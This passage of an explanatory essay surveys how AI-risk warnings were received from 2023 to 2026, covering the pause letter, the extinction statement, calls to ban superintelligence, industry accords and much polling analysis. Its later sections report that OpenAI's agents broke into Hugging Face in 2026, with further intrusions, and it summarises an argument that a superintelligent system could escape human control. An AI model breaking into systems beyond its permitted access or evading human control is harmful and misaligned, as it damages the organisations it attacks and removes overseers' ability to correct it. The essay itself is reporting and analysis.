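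Alexander is not neutral, since he helped write the AI Futures Project's scenario, and academics also benefit when their field seems very important. Altman's early warnings may have helped him attract money and staff. But the idea that these warnings are marketing doesn't explain why people with no product to sell would be so worried.

The argument that warnings of catastrophe serve the industry also fits poorly with the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. Hanna told KQED that Kokotajlo works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth.

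If the warnings are lobbying, they have not worked well in Washington. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that people in Washington are losing patience with AI leaders and see them as a political liability. The companies might still have expected the warnings to help them.

### When a speaker's motive matters

Like Thierer's reasons why people exaggerate dangers, a person's motive for giving a warning doesn't show whether the warning is true. AI could still be dangerous even if every AI executive were exaggerating to raise money. Their warnings could also be sincere and mistaken, since sincere people are often wrong. Bender and Hanna profit from a book about hype, but that doesn't make them wrong about Williams's arrest.

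A speaker's motives matter more when nobody else can check the claim. Much of the evidence about dangerous behavior in AI systems comes from tests inside the companies that build them. Readers of the GPT-4 story could not tell how much help the model had received, so they had good reason to doubt it until they could see the prompts. The public would have less need to guess at a company's motives if auditors did not depend on the company for their work and could publish without its permission. This is why Stosz's complaint about companies choosing their own auditors is important.

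## How warnings about AI were received, 2023 to 2026

People who have warned about AI since 2023 have asked for very different things. Some wanted a six-month pause, others wanted a worldwide ban, and others mainly wanted independent inspectors inside AI companies. Companies and governments have mostly agreed to the least burdensome requests.

### A pause and a sentence

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a pause in AI development. The signers, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Gebru and her colleagues criticized the letter for ignoring present harm.

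No major laboratory stopped. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, didn't sign because he thought six months was far too short. He wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely.

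In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easier than signing the pause letter because it didn't commit them to doing anything.

Politicians also found the sentence easier to accept. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September. In October, President Biden ordered companies to share the safety test results of their most powerful models with the government. At Britain's summit in November, governments including those of the United States and China agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

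### Banning superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what a system will want. They think a superintelligent system would probably want something that has no place for humans, and that people could not stop it. They therefore want a treaty that bans work on superintelligence everywhere. Governments would monitor large collections of AI chips and, as a last resort, bomb a data center that broke the rules.

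The book became a bestseller, but some people who share its authors' concern found it unconvincing. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, objected that the book doesn't allow enough for gradual progress, during which researchers could learn from the failures of weaker systems. The remedy is also much harder to carry out than a ban on spray cans, because it needs rival governments to inspect each other, as the plans for controlling the atomic bomb did.

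Still, the idea of a ban spread. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, was among the signers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban developing superintelligence, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

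### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In July 2026, AI employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei gave his September 12 essay a similar title, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they develop new models, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

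Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Some researchers were more worried than their employers. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that one researcher had publicly left Anthropic that month over the danger. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent.

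The companies' agreement required little of them at first. Each could say it would slow down if its rivals did, then carry on because they hadn't. Only governments could force all of them to slow down together, and Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Sanders and Bannon both called for federal action, but the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

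On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord resembles the first of Amodei's steps, but nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Von der Leyen was more cautious, announcing talks with the leading laboratories and international work on model testing and early warnings of danger, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

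AI had also become an election issue by late October. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* calls AI an important subject in the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's policy, especially his support for data centers.

### When Americans became worried

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned. The figures by age come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

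| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the overall rise came between December 2022 and August 2023. Both 2023 warnings came in that period, as did the release of GPT-4 and the months when millions of people first tried ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2023) found that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points over the same months, and that concern grew among these people. They had heard about the product and the warnings at the same time, so the survey can't separate the effects of the two.

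The overall figure has barely changed since then, but between 2023 and 2026 concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. A general warning about AI would not easily explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. Worry about jobs may explain part of the rise among the young, because the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years.

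Other surveys show different trends. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 39 percent of Americans say AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025 but close to the 40 percent recorded in 2023, so whether concern appears to have risen depends on the starting year. Since 2020, Research!America (2026) has asked people to choose between a hopeful statement about AI's potential and a cautionary one about risks such as lost jobs and privacy. Agreement with the hopeful statement fell from about 52 to 43 percent, while agreement with the cautionary one rose from about 33 to 49 percent.

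Many Americans were worried that AI could threaten human existence before either of the 2023 warnings. In a Monmouth University poll from January 2023, listed by the research group AI Impacts, 55 percent said they were. In April, just after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The two polls asked different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern fell after the letter. When YouGov (2023) repeated its question in November, after the extinction statement, the figure was 43 percent.

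The statement may have had more effect in Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a sudden 10-point rise in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival, a question YouGov had been asking for six years. People can say they are concerned about AI without comparing it with other dangers, but they have to make that comparison to name it as a top threat. The statement made the same comparison when it put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, so people may have learned from it to add AI to the list. But ChatGPT was also new in Britain and could explain the rise too.

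### How the question changes the answer

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey from February and March 2026 in which 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years and 42 percent expected a negative one. But 57 percent expected it to help medical research. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found the same pattern more widely. People like AI more when it seems to help a professional, such as a doctor, than when it seems to replace human judgment or threaten their rights. Answers to a question about "AI" in general therefore combine opinions about several different uses.

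The choices on offer matter too. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
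| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The second row shows that most voters would rather have standards, but a campaigner who published only the last row could claim that most want a ban. The wording favored standards, because that option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the option without regulation made users responsible for any illegal activity. Even so, support for federal oversight stayed between 59 and 78 percent in eight versions of the question, so wording alone can't explain that support.

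The institute's figure of 86 percent support for a guaranteed "off switch" is less informative, because few people would object to being able to turn off a dangerous machine. Respondents only had to agree or disagree, and they weren't told what the switch would cost or how it would work.

The institute's results by age also conflict with Pew's from the same month. The institute found that concern rose with age, from 41 percent among voters under 35 to 73 percent among those 65 and over, while Pew found little difference between the youngest and oldest adults. Pew's figures are probably more reliable, because Pew draws its sample at random, while the institute used online panels that people choose to join, and some young members of such panels answer carelessly.

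The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, tested optimistic and cautious language more directly. It surveyed almost 6,200 people, with extra respondents in six states, and showed voters quotations without saying who had written them (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*).

| Source of the quotation | What it said | Voters who agreed |
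|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must exercise moral judgment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks | The United States must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

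More people agreed with Hawley's dystopian framing than with Altman's utopian one. Still, only 18 percent disagreed with Altman, while 31 percent disagreed with Andreessen. Both men promise a far better world, but Altman describes what people might gain, while Andreessen says they have a duty to help build it. The Pope's quotation was the most popular. It asks engineers to be conscientious, which is hardly a warning, and people can support it whether they love AI or hate it.

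### Why AI did not divide voters, and signs that it may

Factory automation and trade have divided voters for decades, but until recently few parties made an issue of AI. To find out why, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In late 2024 they randomly assigned participants to read either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation.

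The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People reacted more to the statement that contradicted their initial view of the technology, so the statements brought opinions closer together. A politician looking for an issue to rouse her supporters against the other side would therefore get little from AI.

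The researchers also offered participants three real petitions. Reading a statement that wasn't pessimistic reduced people's willingness to sign one by about 3 points. The paper's subtitle says that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, which is too broad if a pessimistic statement doesn't have the same effect. About 43 percent of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3 percent signed one on the website.

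The working paper has not gone through peer review, and its experiment was about jobs, not extinction. The experiment also took place before Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar issue from politicians they trust, so a prominent politician can divide them even when a speech by an invented politician would not.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals worried about this rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups had access to the same facts about AI, so the difference probably reflects whom they listen to or trust.

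Partisan differences are smaller on some remedies. Annenberg found in early 2026 that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Blaze reports that in Public First's September poll for Politico, 58 percent of people on the left and 44 percent of those on the right wanted to pause AI development, while 40 percent of those on the right wanted it to continue.

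### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. When Pew surveyed more than 1,000 of them in 2024, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. This optimism is compatible with the fears of extinction that AI researchers reported in the survey Scott Alexander cites, since a researcher can think that AI will probably do a great deal of good and still give it a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

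In the Public First poll, 17 percent of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Few of the researchers who put the chance at 10 percent would agree, although campaigners could cite both groups as worried about extinction.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 members of the American public with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. The public most feared losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the people on the list talked more about regulation and saw many benefits. Academics and non-billionaires on the list had views closer to the public's.

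The comparison is uneven because the public answered direct questions about hopes and fears, while the researchers took the influential people's views from magazine interviews about their work. An executive talking to a reporter about her company will naturally mention its benefits. Experts also choose to work in AI and often earn a good living from it, so their optimism may reflect self-interest as well as knowledge.

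### Worry is not the same as priority

A voter can be very concerned about AI, the cost of living and her local hospital, but vote based only on the cost of living. Polls that cover only AI can't show whether the issue would affect her vote.

The Institute for Family Studies asked parents to choose their worries about their children's future from a list. Thirty-eight percent chose AI's effect on their children's job prospects, compared with 51 percent for health, 50 percent for crime and 21 percent for climate change. AI was a middling concern for these parents, though most of them had not thought about it four years earlier.

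Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent said "about the same", the largest share for any of the eight. Those voters had little reason to base their vote on AI, however worried they were about it.

The institute also showed voters candidates whose party and position on AI were randomly assigned, and found that voters preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. The experiment doesn't measure how many votes this position would win, because the voters weren't also considering the candidates' views on taxes or abortion. In June, 74 percent of voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue. The races in Ohio and Michigan suggest that they were right, although candidates there argued about data centers as well as dangerous AI.

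### Did words or events change opinion in 2026?

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and further reports of intrusions followed through September. If the incidents alarmed people, polls taken after July should show more concern than earlier ones.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30 that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That was little changed from March, perhaps because people don't expect an attack on a software company to affect their daily lives. In the same poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent), even after months of news about agents.

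The Straits Times reports that the share of Reuters/Ipsos poll respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people, and if the August poll surveyed about as many, a difference of up to about 4 points could easily be due to chance. The August figure also doesn't show opinion before the attack became public, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

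Comparing results from different pollsters can be misleading. In May YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives a figure of 64 percent from an AP-NORC poll published in October. The two pollsters may simply have treated undecided people differently, since YouGov's answers add up to 100 percent without anyone who was unsure. The lower figure is therefore not good evidence that the intrusions reassured people.

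Polls on support for a pause are also hard to compare because their questions differed. In April 2023, 69 percent of Americans told YouGov that they supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. In September 2026, 48 percent chose a pause in the Public First poll. The 2023 question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while the 2026 question offered continued development as an alternative. These differences may explain more of the 21-point fall than any change in public opinion does.

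Some polls from the autumn of 2026 may reflect the incidents. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, compared with 65 percent for lost jobs and 33 percent for human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Reading about AI agents hacking into companies might well have led people to answer this way, but we can't tell without an earlier poll that asked the same question.

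Even a clear rise after July would not show whether the warnings or the incidents had caused it. Amodei published his essay while the incidents were still in the news, and 69 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Almost everyone learned about the intrusions from companies, reporters and campaigners, who also interpreted them. A researcher could randomly assign some people to read a plain account of the attack and others to read Amodei's warning, but by September many participants would already have heard both.

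Opposition to local data centers grew sharply in 2026, mostly before the intrusions. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares its survey from February and March with another from June and July, in which 1,241 of the same people took part. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent overall and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Residents can oppose a data center because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, whatever they believe about superintelligence.
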